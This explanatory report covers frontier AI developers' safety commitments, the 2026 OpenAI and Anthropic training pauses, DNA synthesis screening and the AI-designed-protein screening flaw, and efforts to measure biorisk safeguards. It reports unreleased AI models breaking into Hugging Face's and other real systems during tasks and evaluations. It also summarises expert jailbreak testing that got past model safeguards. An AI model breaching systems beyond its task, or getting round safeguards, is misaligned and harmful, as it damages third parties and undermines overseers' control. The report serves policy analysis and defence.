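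Fixes made after release can't prevent harm that happens before it, such as a model under test breaking into someone else's computers, and they can't undo a single catastrophic misuse. For those dangers, a safeguard has to be ready on time, and a promise to wait for it matters more.

### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out the safeguards the company would need at certain capability levels before going further. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures fell behind.

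Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025 version) describes what the company would do if a model needed stronger safeguards than it could provide immediately. Anthropic would first try temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some answers. If those weren't possible, it would replace the released model with a weaker one or, if it couldn't protect the weights from theft, delete them. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough. A lack of protections against misuse by customers would not stop training.

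Anthropic's promise was narrower than its reputation suggested, with thresholds only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for the automation of AI research. It listed hacking as a capability that needed further study. A footnote also allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the danger. It said that in that case it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

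### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against amateurs making known chemical or biological weapons. For more advanced capabilities, it recommends security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model, but it does not promise to reach that standard alone.

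Anthropic has replaced some of the old requirements with a roadmap of safety goals, which it can miss without breaking a commitment, and a *Risk Report* published every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that other developers' models already create similar risks, it must explain the comparison. If that argument is a major reason for the decision, the company's board and an independent trust must also approve the report.

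Anthropic's promise to delay remains in an appendix. It depends on competitors and applies to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic currently defines as those able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly leads | Delay until it can make a strong case for safety, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
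| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, has strong safeguards | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table has no row for a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a close rival forces the leader to cut its precautions, so the commitment to delay does not cover the situation where the pressure to cut them is greatest. However, in April, Anthropic (2026) added a sentence clarifying that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate.

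Version 3.0 also has no threshold for hacking, but six weeks after it took effect, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale because of the model's hacking ability. A developer can therefore hold a model back without a formal commitment to do so, although outsiders cannot count on this in advance.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others continued, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

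Anthropic also found its thresholds hard to apply. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and developers release more powerful models before such studies finish. Anthropic took precautions anyway, but the uncertain evidence made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to do the same.

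Companies may be unable to put some of the safeguards in place alone. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. A company that pledged to wait for such protection could have to stop indefinitely.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy its most significant update yet. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments and will now release a model whenever it finds its own arguments reasonable. He still prefers that Anthropic retreat openly rather than silently break the promise later.

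His objection has force because a commitment is most useful when it is hard to keep. If a developer will wait only while it leads, its rivals learn that they can end the wait by catching up. Anthropic would reply that waiting after they have caught up protects nobody. This is largely right for most misuse, since attackers can switch to the rival's model. It is less convincing when the danger is the developer's own model escaping control during training or testing, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make that accident any less harmful.

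Anthropic also gives some evidence that commitments can spread. It says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies later added classifiers against biological misuse. It also says that the principles behind the frameworks helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. However, Anthropic is describing its own influence, and governments might have passed similar laws without it. The model does not account for imitation or reputation, because rivals in it respond to one another only through the pressure to win.

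### OpenAI's rival-release clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar exception. The framework requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model with a *High* capability, one that significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. A *Critical* capability, one that creates a new kind of threat, requires safeguards during development too. If another developer releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that field.

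Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when OpenAI announced it, but the one-sentence version it quoted leaves out conditions in the full text. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to show this.

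The last condition would prevent two developers with the same clause from repeatedly undercutting each other, because neither could make its safeguards weaker than the other's. But it sets a very low minimum if the other model is open-weight and attackers can easily bypass its refusals, since even a filter that stops one harmful request in ten would be more protective. The main constraint is then the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met that condition.

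OpenAI's exception is worded more strictly than the one in Anthropic's 2025 footnote, which set no minimum for Anthropic's safeguards relative to the rival's. Under version 3.0, Anthropic must explain any reliance on the risks its rivals pose, but it has to stay safer than they are only where it knows that all of them have strong safeguards.

The clause dates from version 2 of the framework, published in April 2025. It may change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework.

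### The pauses of 2026

In August, OpenAI paused some of its most valuable work for two reasons. One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face's systems while trying to complete a task, and evaluations of another unreleased model, Astra, suggested that its hacking ability might be Critical, as described in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

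| Date | OpenAI's action |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announces that it can't rule out the Critical level for Astra, and pauses Astra work that doesn't meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | Reports a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning; keeps its largest planned run and many Astra and cyber projects on hold |
| 1 September | Designates Astra its first Critical model |

The new requirements included isolated test environments, limits on network access, stronger protection for model weights and more monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also built a monitoring system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

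In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave both the break-in and Astra's test results as reasons for the changes. The threshold probably triggered the pause on Astra, since OpenAI announced the pause the day after concluding that the model might be Critical. The break-in better explains the restrictions on other models that could run code or reach the internet. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training After Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI said the changes were not solely a response to the break-in.

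The threshold did not work quite as planned. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. At first, before it was sure of Astra's level, OpenAI stopped only the work that failed its new requirements. In 2025 it had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, two weeks before it designated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026).

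Competition seems to have played a different role than it does in the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke of an urgent need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. He treated other developers' progress as a reason to improve safeguards quickly, not to lower them.

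The pause slowed research. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed with their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took. The two-week delay to that training was roughly a tenth of the four to seven months by which open-weight models trail in hacking, so it would not by itself have let them catch up. A rival with a closed model might have been much closer. OpenAI also had a selfish reason to stop, because a model that can escape its test environment endangers the company's own systems.

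In September OpenAI went further and decided not to release a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. A developer that cancels a release loses possible sales as well as time. But AISI has since tested a GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI evidently kept developing the series.

Anthropic paused some of its training that year too. According to Free Press Journal, it had found that its models had breached real systems during evaluations, so the pause was more likely a response to those breaches than to a competitor. None of the three situations in its policy's appendix clearly required the pause, so Anthropic seems to have used the freedom to pause that it had spelled out in April.

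These decisions weaken the case that a leading developer can't wait unless its competitors do too. Both companies stopped valuable work without first getting their competitors to stop. The decisions are much weaker evidence about whether a developer could pause alone for a year or more, which some of the safeguards Anthropic considers impossible to build alone might require.

### Agreeing on a pace

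The pauses came in a year when people were also calling for developers to coordinate their pace. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to take more precautions than they would choose separately, and their model shows how strong the temptation to cheat would be. When two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, and *μ* and enmity are both 1, each expects a payoff of 0.25 without an agreement and 0.5 if both promise total safety and keep the promise.

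If one team secretly lowers its safety level to about 0.82 while the other keeps the agreement, its expected payoff rises by 0.04 to 0.54. The other team's expected payoff falls to 0.33, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 12 per cent. Because the cheater gains so little, even a small penalty would remove the temptation if inspectors could reliably detect the breach. Agreement would be harder with more teams or weaker inspection.

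For dual-use capabilities, the effect of a slowdown also depends on what developers agree to delay. Suppose closed developers delay frontier training by two months, but open-weight developers keep to their schedule. The lag falls from four months to two, and with a six-month deployment time constant, exposure rises from 3.1 months to 4.3. If the closed developers instead finish training on time and delay only the public release, defenders can use the model in the meantime and lose nothing. Delaying training would shorten the lag less if open-weight developers depend on learning from closed models' answers, because their progress would slow too.

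Anthropic wants outside bodies to decide which developers must make a safety case and whether that case is good enough. It thinks national regulation, harmonised across countries, would be the best approach, but independent auditors could start sooner on a voluntary basis. Auditors would need to see both a developer's safeguards and its capabilities. In the model, telling rivals about capabilities tends to increase the pressure to cut precautions, so an auditor might do better to publish its verdict on the safeguards and keep the developer's exact progress confidential.

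## DNA synthesis screening: a safeguard that takes longer to build

A developer's safeguards protect people only from the models that developer controls. *DNA synthesis screening* is a societal safeguard that works whichever model an attacker uses, including one whose weights a developer has published. Laboratories usually buy custom DNA from specialist suppliers, who build it from a sequence the customer sends. With screening, these suppliers check orders and customers before shipping. An AI model can give advice but can't supply the DNA, and as Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit, pointed out on a Microsoft Research podcast in 2025, a biological threat can do no harm until someone physically makes it.

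### How suppliers check an order

*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* describes two checks on DNA orders. *Sequence screening* compares the order with databases of sequences from regulated pathogens. If the software finds a match, *legitimacy screening* establishes whether the customer has a good reason for ordering the sequence. Many customers do, because research on vaccines and diagnostic tests often requires DNA from dangerous pathogens.

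The largest industry group is the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), which has more than 40 members in ten countries. Its members promise to supply DNA from regulated pathogens and toxins only to genuine laboratories doing legitimate research (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). American suppliers can report suspicious orders to the FBI.

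People disagree about how much protection screening gives. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* calls synthetic DNA the most valuable point at which to block a biological attack, because almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen depends on it. Sceptics cited by Epstein and colleagues argue that buying DNA is only the first step in a difficult process, that pathogens can be obtained in other ways, and that laboratory work takes practical skill that is hard to write down. If AI models become good at teaching that skill, the need for it will be less of a barrier and control over materials will matter more.

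### The flaw found in October 2023

Screening software mostly looks for similarity to known dangerous sequences. AI tools for protein design, many of them free to download, can propose a protein that might do the same job as a dangerous one but has a quite different sequence. In October 2023, Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft used such tools to redesign a known toxin thousands of times on a computer. Two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, ran the designs through their screening software, which did not flag them.

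Wittmann and Horvitz had prepared the example for a workshop on AI safety. At the workshop, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised them not to distribute their paper (The Tech, 2025). They told a few trusted people in government and industry instead, and assembled a team to repair the software. The dates below come from the podcast and from Horvitz's account in *The Paraphrase Project*.

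| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Wittmann and Horvitz find the flaw and write a confidential report |
| One to two weeks later | Major screening tools have a first fix |
| About July 2024 | The team tells IGSC members and points them to updated software |
| December 2024 | The team publishes a preliminary paper without the sensitive details |
| 2 October 2025 | *Science* publishes the peer-reviewed study |

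Wittmann's figure of one to two weeks seems to conflict with Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, which describes ten months of discreet work on a patch for suppliers worldwide. The likely explanation is that the first fix dealt with the original toxin, and the team then had to check whether it worked for others. They extended the test to 72 harmful proteins and about 76,000 designs, and ran these through four screening tools.

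Before the update, one tool missed more than 75 per cent of the potential toxins, though others did better, according to *Science* magazine's news story *Made-to-order bioweapons?*. After the update, the tools missed about 3 per cent of the variants, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. Integrated DNA Technologies, which took part in the study, also reports a 97 per cent detection rate. The improvement was large, but subtracting 3 from 75 doesn't measure it, because the 75 per cent figure is for a single weak tool and the 3 per cent figure is for the updated tools together.

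### Why the defenders finished first

The design tools were already public when Wittmann and Horvitz found the flaw, so there was no lag in the usual sense. Defenders had a head start because they knew about the flaw and, as far as anyone has reported, attackers did not. That head start would have ended as soon as an attacker found the flaw too. If the chance of that was 5 per cent a month (an illustrative figure), the chance of it happening in the nine months before the wider industry heard about the flaw was 37 per cent. For a supplier that received the first fix within two weeks, the chance of it happening before the fix arrived was under 3 per cent.

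Having few screening tools to repair helped most. Many suppliers can use the same software, so repairing a few tools protects a large part of the industry. Project Glasswing, by contrast, depended on many separate open-source projects. The IGSC also already existed, so competing suppliers had a trusted way to share the warning and the update.

The screening flaw also seems to have stayed secret for many months, probably because fewer people needed to know about it, whereas someone tried to exploit the PHP flaws before the patches came out. Suppliers could install the screening fix without new equipment or the risk of shutting down a hospital.

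Finally, "close to zero" people have tried to make malicious proteins, according to James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist and chairs the IGSC. Attackers constantly target web servers, so a nine-month delay in fixing a known flaw in one would be much more dangerous. The screening study is therefore good evidence that a small industry can repair its software quickly, but it doesn't show that the industry could have done so before a determined attacker exploited the flaw.

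Publication created its own patch gap, because a full account might have helped someone get past a supplier that hadn't updated its screening. The team withheld some details, and reviewers at *Science* asked for them. As a compromise, IBBIS now controls access to the designs, the screening results and the code. Applicants need an affiliation with a recognised institution or a good explanation, and IBBIS tells those it rejects why. According to Wittmann, the team spent 18 months to two years deciding what to release, far longer than the fix took.

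### What the updated software may miss

The 3 per cent that got through are not necessarily dangerous, because the team worked entirely on computers and doesn't know which designs would function as real proteins. A later laboratory study using harmless proteins suggested that the design tools may not yet be good enough to produce a protein that both works and escapes the updated software (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*).

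Wittmann and colleagues also ran a harder test of the four updated tools, published in July 2026. Two remained reliable without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous sequences and the other raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better. A supplier choosing between tools may therefore have to prioritise either ordinary threats or heavily redesigned ones.

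All of these tools still depend on some resemblance to known sequences. Wittmann and colleagues expect that current screening would fail if AI could design working proteins with almost no such resemblance. The obvious replacement is software that predicts what a sequence does, but none is ready for use. The researchers also doubt that very short sequences would contain enough information on their own, so suppliers might have to rely more on what they know about the customer.

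It is hard to say how long the current screening software will stay effective. *ADAPT*, a proposal for a programme to detect AI-enabled biological threats, notes that the US National Academy of Sciences judged in April 2025 that AI tools could not design a virus from scratch, and that five months later researchers published the first working viral genomes generated entirely by AI. The genomes were for a virus that infects only bacteria, and existing screening could still detect them because they closely resembled natural ones. Diggans would like the Microsoft exercise repeated every six months, which is about as long as the lag in hacking.

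### Suppliers who don't screen

The update helped only suppliers that screen. Adoption remains limited, and cost is a major reason. Software can check a sequence cheaply, but people have to investigate the matches. Suppose one order in a million is malicious and the software wrongly flags one harmless order in a hundred. Staff would then investigate about 10,000 harmless orders for every malicious one. DNA prices have fallen steadily, but the pay of experts who can judge flagged orders has not, so screening takes up a growing share of a supplier's costs.

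This puts careful suppliers at a disadvantage, like careful AI developers whose rivals don't wait. Governments may also hesitate to impose on their own companies a cost that foreign competitors avoid. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes free, automated software that keeps customers' orders confidential, and suggests it could remove this objection. But free software reduces the cost of the first check more than that of the second, because a supplier still has to decide what to do about a suspicious customer.

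IFP estimates that about 80 per cent of commercial suppliers would have to screen orders to reduce the risk meaningfully. Because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, IFP argues that attackers shouldn't be able to tell which suppliers do. Someone who has to guess would then have an 80 per cent chance of choosing a supplier that checks the order and may report it, which could deter many people from trying.

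In the race model, coverage reaches 80 per cent after 1.6 times the deployment time constant. This takes 9.7 months with a six-month constant, and defenders would need a constant of about 4.3 months to reach 80 per cent within a seven-month lag. Voluntary adoption has been far slower, and IFP concludes that two decades of it have not produced enough coverage. An earlier report, from 2015, found widespread voluntary compliance, but it assessed suppliers against American guidance that covered only one type of DNA.

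Another drawback of depending on uncertainty is that researchers who may buy only from approved suppliers need to know who those suppliers are, and a public list also shows which suppliers aren't on it. A law covering every supplier would avoid this problem within one country, but not across borders.

### Bench-top machines

A laboratory with a *bench-top synthesiser* can make DNA on site instead of ordering it. Voluntary American guidance from 2023 asks manufacturers of machines that can make dangerous sequences to sell them only to legitimate customers, build screening into them and keep records of their use. In AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), Diggans describes customer checks by equipment makers as one of several layers of control.

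A manufacturer that checks the first buyer still knows little about who will use the machine five years later. When the government consulted on the guidance, several people pointed out that manufacturers would have to track each machine throughout its life. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* adds that the screening on these machines will be hard to keep tamper-proof, because their owners have physical control of them.

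Rules for new machines would also take effect slowly. If a machine lasts ten years and the total number stays constant, a rule on new sales would cover only 5 per cent of machines after six months. Coverage would rise faster if the market grew or if manufacturers could add screening to existing machines through a software update. It would therefore be much easier to require screening now than after thousands of laboratories have bought machines without it.

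### Screening rules in 2026

In December 2006, a US government advisory board recommended making federal research money conditional on buying DNA from suppliers that screen. The government instead issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and broadened it in 2023. An executive order then made screening a funding condition, about 17 years after the board's advice. Another order cancelled that requirement in mid-2025, before the new system was established.

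NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that the executive branch has since designed a replacement screening policy for federally funded science. A funding condition can have a wide effect because grant holders buy a large share of the DNA sold in the United States, and suppliers that want their business have to comply. But it doesn't bind suppliers whose customers are all private or foreign. NTI wants Congress to cover those suppliers and points out that the legal text already exists.

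In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) finds support for screening in both parties and in the industry, and names congressional gridlock as one of the main obstacles. A forum post, *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening*, criticizes one bill because it would treat software that predicts a sequence's function as a research project with no deadline, and because its rules for bench-top machines would cover sales but not use. These are real gaps, but waiting for such software before passing a law would leave ordinary screening optional for years.

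Britain's screening guidance, published in October 2024, is also voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed binding rules as part of a wider biotechnology law, which needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states. Hopkins thinks American rules could spread without a treaty if foreign suppliers had to screen in order to sell in the United States.

The lag matters very little when a safeguard depends on a slow legal process. If a law takes two years to pass and suppliers then adopt screening with a six-month time constant, a lag of 5.5 months leaves an average exposure of 24.5 months. Three more months of lag would reduce that to 21.5 months, whereas starting work on the law a year earlier would reduce it to 12.5. Managed access to an AI model can't provide enough time for a safeguard like this, so work on it has to begin well before the dangerous model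 exists.

### Defences against an outbreak

If someone gets past every check, protection depends on public health. Leicht and Phillips-Robins consider perfect resilience to pathogens nearly impossible, but partial protection can be useful. The table compares the main defences with a lag of four to seven months, which AISI measured for hacking and which may differ for biology. The entries are rough judgements about what is practical, not measured lead times.

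| Defence | Feasible in four to seven months | Likely to take longer |
|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Updating software at suppliers that already screen | Reaching other suppliers, passing laws, replacing old machines |
| Protective equipment | Buying and distributing masks that manufacturers already have or can soon make | Stockpiles for whole populations, new factories |
| Clean indoor air | Portable filters in hospitals and other priority buildings | New ventilation in most buildings |
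| Outbreak detection | More sampling by laboratories that already do it | A worldwide network able to recognise unfamiliar pathogens |
| Vaccines | Planning trials and reserving factory space | Developing, testing, producing and distributing a new vaccine |

Vaccines don't fit the race model well, because developers usually can't start on a specific vaccine until they know the pathogen. Regulators authorised the first widely used Covid vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was remarkably fast, but most of the world waited much longer for doses. Even with a two-year lag, developers couldn't finish a vaccine against an unknown disease, but they could build factories and test general methods, which would shorten the wait once an outbreak began.

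Masks and clean air work against many airborne diseases, including new ones, and can be valuable without being perfect. Suppose each case would infect three other people. Masks that halve transmission, or cleaner air that cuts it by 40 per cent, would only slow the outbreak. Together, they would reduce the number of people each case infects to 0.9, and the outbreak would shrink.

Early detection makes the other defences more effective. If cases double every week, discovering an outbreak four weeks earlier means responding when it is one-sixteenth the size. But a government with good monitoring and no masks would mostly just learn earlier about an outbreak it couldn't control.

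The measures that could be finished within the lag are therefore extensions of something already in place, such as a software update or extra sampling. A first stock of masks for hospital staff and other essential workers also seems feasible. All of these would also help in a natural epidemic, which makes it easier to justify paying for them before anyone is sure how much AI increases the risk.

### An open-weight model with biological ability

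When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific background make biological weapons. Steven Adler, who formerly led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, argued that month in *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* (2025) that other developers would soon match the model, since Anthropic had no secret technique. DeepSeek had needed only about four months to roughly match OpenAI's o1, and had published its model for anyone to download.

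If open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, an equivalent of Opus 4 would have arrived between September and December 2025. GLM-5.2 matched the later Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, though not necessarily in biology, so open-weight models had probably caught up with Opus 4 in general ability by June 2026. The tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro showed that refusals won't reliably keep users from getting whatever biological knowledge such models have.

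Adler acknowledges several reasons for doubt. Anthropic may have been wrong about Opus 4, since it failed to rule out a danger but didn't demonstrate one. Few people want to cause mass harm with a biological weapon, and obtaining laboratory materials may be a bigger obstacle than knowledge. Adler thinks it's unwise to rely on these points. The difficulty of obtaining materials depends partly on policy, because it is only a serious obstacle if suppliers check who is buying them.

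Adler mainly proposes measures that target the models. He wants compulsory testing, perhaps with a minimum period so that competition doesn't shorten it, and agreements with China and other powers on how developers build and use AI. He recognises that an American testing law wouldn't bind a foreign developer that publishes its weights. An international agreement could take years.

Wittmann would put more effort into the systems around the models. He argues that a developer can often recognise a harmful picture, but the same protein design tool serves good and bad purposes, and its output doesn't show which the user intends. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* reports that only a handful of biological design tools have built-in safeguards, and that users have undone those in one tool after its release.

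A novice advised by a chatbot still needs DNA for a known threat, which up-to-date screening is good at catching. Threats made with advanced design tools are harder to screen for, because the tools could eventually produce dangerous sequences that screening software doesn't recognise. Restricting the most capable of these tools would give researchers more time to develop function-based screening. FAS's *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends this kind of combination, limiting capabilities that favour attackers while governments strengthen defences and public health.

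On this evidence, the world was only partly ready in 2026. Suppliers that screened with updated software could probably stop most attempts to order known threats, even from someone using an excellent open-weight model. Customers of suppliers that didn't screen, and owners of bench-top machines without screening, faced no such check. Closing those gaps requires laws and inspections in many countries, though no scientific breakthrough. That takes longer than releasing an open-weight model, which is available the day its developer decides to publish the weights.

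## Why the effect of a safeguard is hard to measure

A government with a limited budget would like to know how much harm each safeguard prevents before it pays for DNA screening inspectors or a stockpile of masks. It can't find out by introducing a safeguard against biological weapons and waiting, because large attacks are so rare that years without one are weak evidence that the safeguard works.

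### Catastrophes are too rare to count

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1.5 per cent a year, and a government introduces a safeguard that it hopes will lower the rate. By the usual statistical standard, it can reject the old rate once the observed result would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening at that rate. If the yearly rate is still *p*, the chance of *n* years without a catastrophe is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5 per cent when:

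n = ln(20)/p

*n* is about 200 years when *p* is 0.015 and about 1,000 years when *p* is 0.003. Both figures hold only if the rate stays constant, but models, attackers and defences can all change within months.

A decade of observation reveals little about whether a safeguard works. An observer might think a safeguard is equally likely to cut the yearly risk of catastrophe from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent or to do nothing. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 96 per cent if the safeguard works and 88 per cent if it doesn't, so after ten such years the observer should be only 52 per cent confident that it works. A catastrophe in the first year would lower the observer's confidence from 50 to 24 per cent, which still wouldn't settle whether the safeguard works.

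In a vaccine trial, researchers might give 20,000 people a vaccine and another 20,000 a placebo during an outbreak. If 200 people in the placebo group fall ill and only 20 in the vaccine group do, chance is not a plausible explanation. A company can test an email filter in a similar way by giving it to a random half of its staff and counting how many people in each half click on fake phishing messages. Both tests have many events to count and a comparison group. Safeguards against a global epidemic can't be tested this way, because such epidemics are rare and would spread from unprotected countries to their neighbours.

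Researchers therefore measure a more common outcome that they expect to be related to the harm, such as success at a laboratory task. The more common the outcome, the less directly it tends to relate to the harm.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial of AI's value to novices, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and leading language models (77 people). Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. Nobody told participants which methods or materials to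 use, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five without them (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

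Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group to succeed. The tasks proved much harder than that, so the trial had little *statistical power*, which is the chance of detecting a real effect. If models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

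There were signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical analysis and estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced success, but a fivefold increase looked unlikely.

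The result may be weak partly because novices can't easily spot bad advice. Joe Torres, an author of the study, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

The trial measured uplift rather than the effect of a safeguard, because the models had their safety classifiers switched off. Measuring a safeguard would require a third group using the same models with the classifiers on, and far more people. A trial would need about 1,500 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 1.4-fold increase from a 6.6 per cent success rate, and about 6,500 per group to detect a safeguard that removed half of that increase.

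Researchers can get clearer results by choosing an easier task. AISI found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The interval, from 2.8 to 7.9, excludes the possibility of no effect. On a written test of virology troubleshooting, Hindustan Times reports average scores of 22 per cent for experts and 28 per cent for novices with models. The models alone scored 55 to 61 per cent, so the novices did not make full use of them.

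A safeguard that prevented models from writing such protocols would look very effective on the written task. It might make much less difference in the laboratory, where most people in Hong and colleagues' trial failed even with unrestricted models. But the trial may underestimate what a determined person could do with more practice, because its participants had eight weeks and 40 per cent of those with models never uploaded an image for advice.

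*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review, found that existing studies were often speculative or had immature methods. The evidence has improved since then. A randomised trial addresses part of that criticism, but it does not test whether people can obtain materials, set up a laboratory and avoid the police, which an attacker would also have to do.

### How long experts take to get past a safeguard

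AISI tests safeguards more directly by asking experts to pose as attackers and look for a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that gets a model to answer many different harmful requests. AISI compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert got past the earlier model's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Getting past the later model's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new technique.

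That is a fortyfold improvement, but only for one pair of models and one of the best-defended subjects. Simple, widely available techniques worked against some other recent models, and AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. More capable models weren't reliably safer either. In a public competition that AISI ran with the company Gray Swan, differences in general capability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

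Hours of expert work are hard to convert into harm prevented. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a model. Seventy would give up on getting past its safeguards within a few minutes, 25 would try for an hour and five would keep working for weeks. If they were all as skilled as AISI's experts, increasing the time needed from 10 minutes to seven hours would stop the 25 but not the five. The benefit is large if most of the danger comes from casual users, but small if only the five most persistent people could ever build a weapon.

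The time it takes to get past a safeguard also depends on whether attackers share what they find. Once someone publishes a jailbreak that took seven hours to develop, other people can copy it in minutes. The developer of a closed model can then block it, so the safeguard's strength depends partly on how quickly the developer notices, which a single test before release doesn't measure.

AISI warns that a model's compliance with a harmful request may not indicate risk, because the answer could be wrong or too hard for a novice to use. Its testers measure how often a safeguard fails, whereas Hong and colleagues measured how much an unprotected model helps. Combining the two results would require a trial in which novices faced the safeguards and could use any jailbreaks they found.

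### Asking forecasters

Forecasters can consider the whole path from a chatbot to an epidemic, including the parts that no experiment covers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. The institute asked them to estimate the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

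| Scenario | Median expert forecast |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with model safeguards and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% |

On these medians, the two measures together would remove about 90 per cent of the risk that AI adds in the influenza scenario. However, the model safeguards in the scenario include a requirement that frontier models stay closed, along with protection against jailbreaks. If an open-weight model with the same ability is already in circulation, the scenario no longer matches the options available. The forecast of 0.4 per cent also covers both measures together, so it doesn't show how much either would achieve alone.

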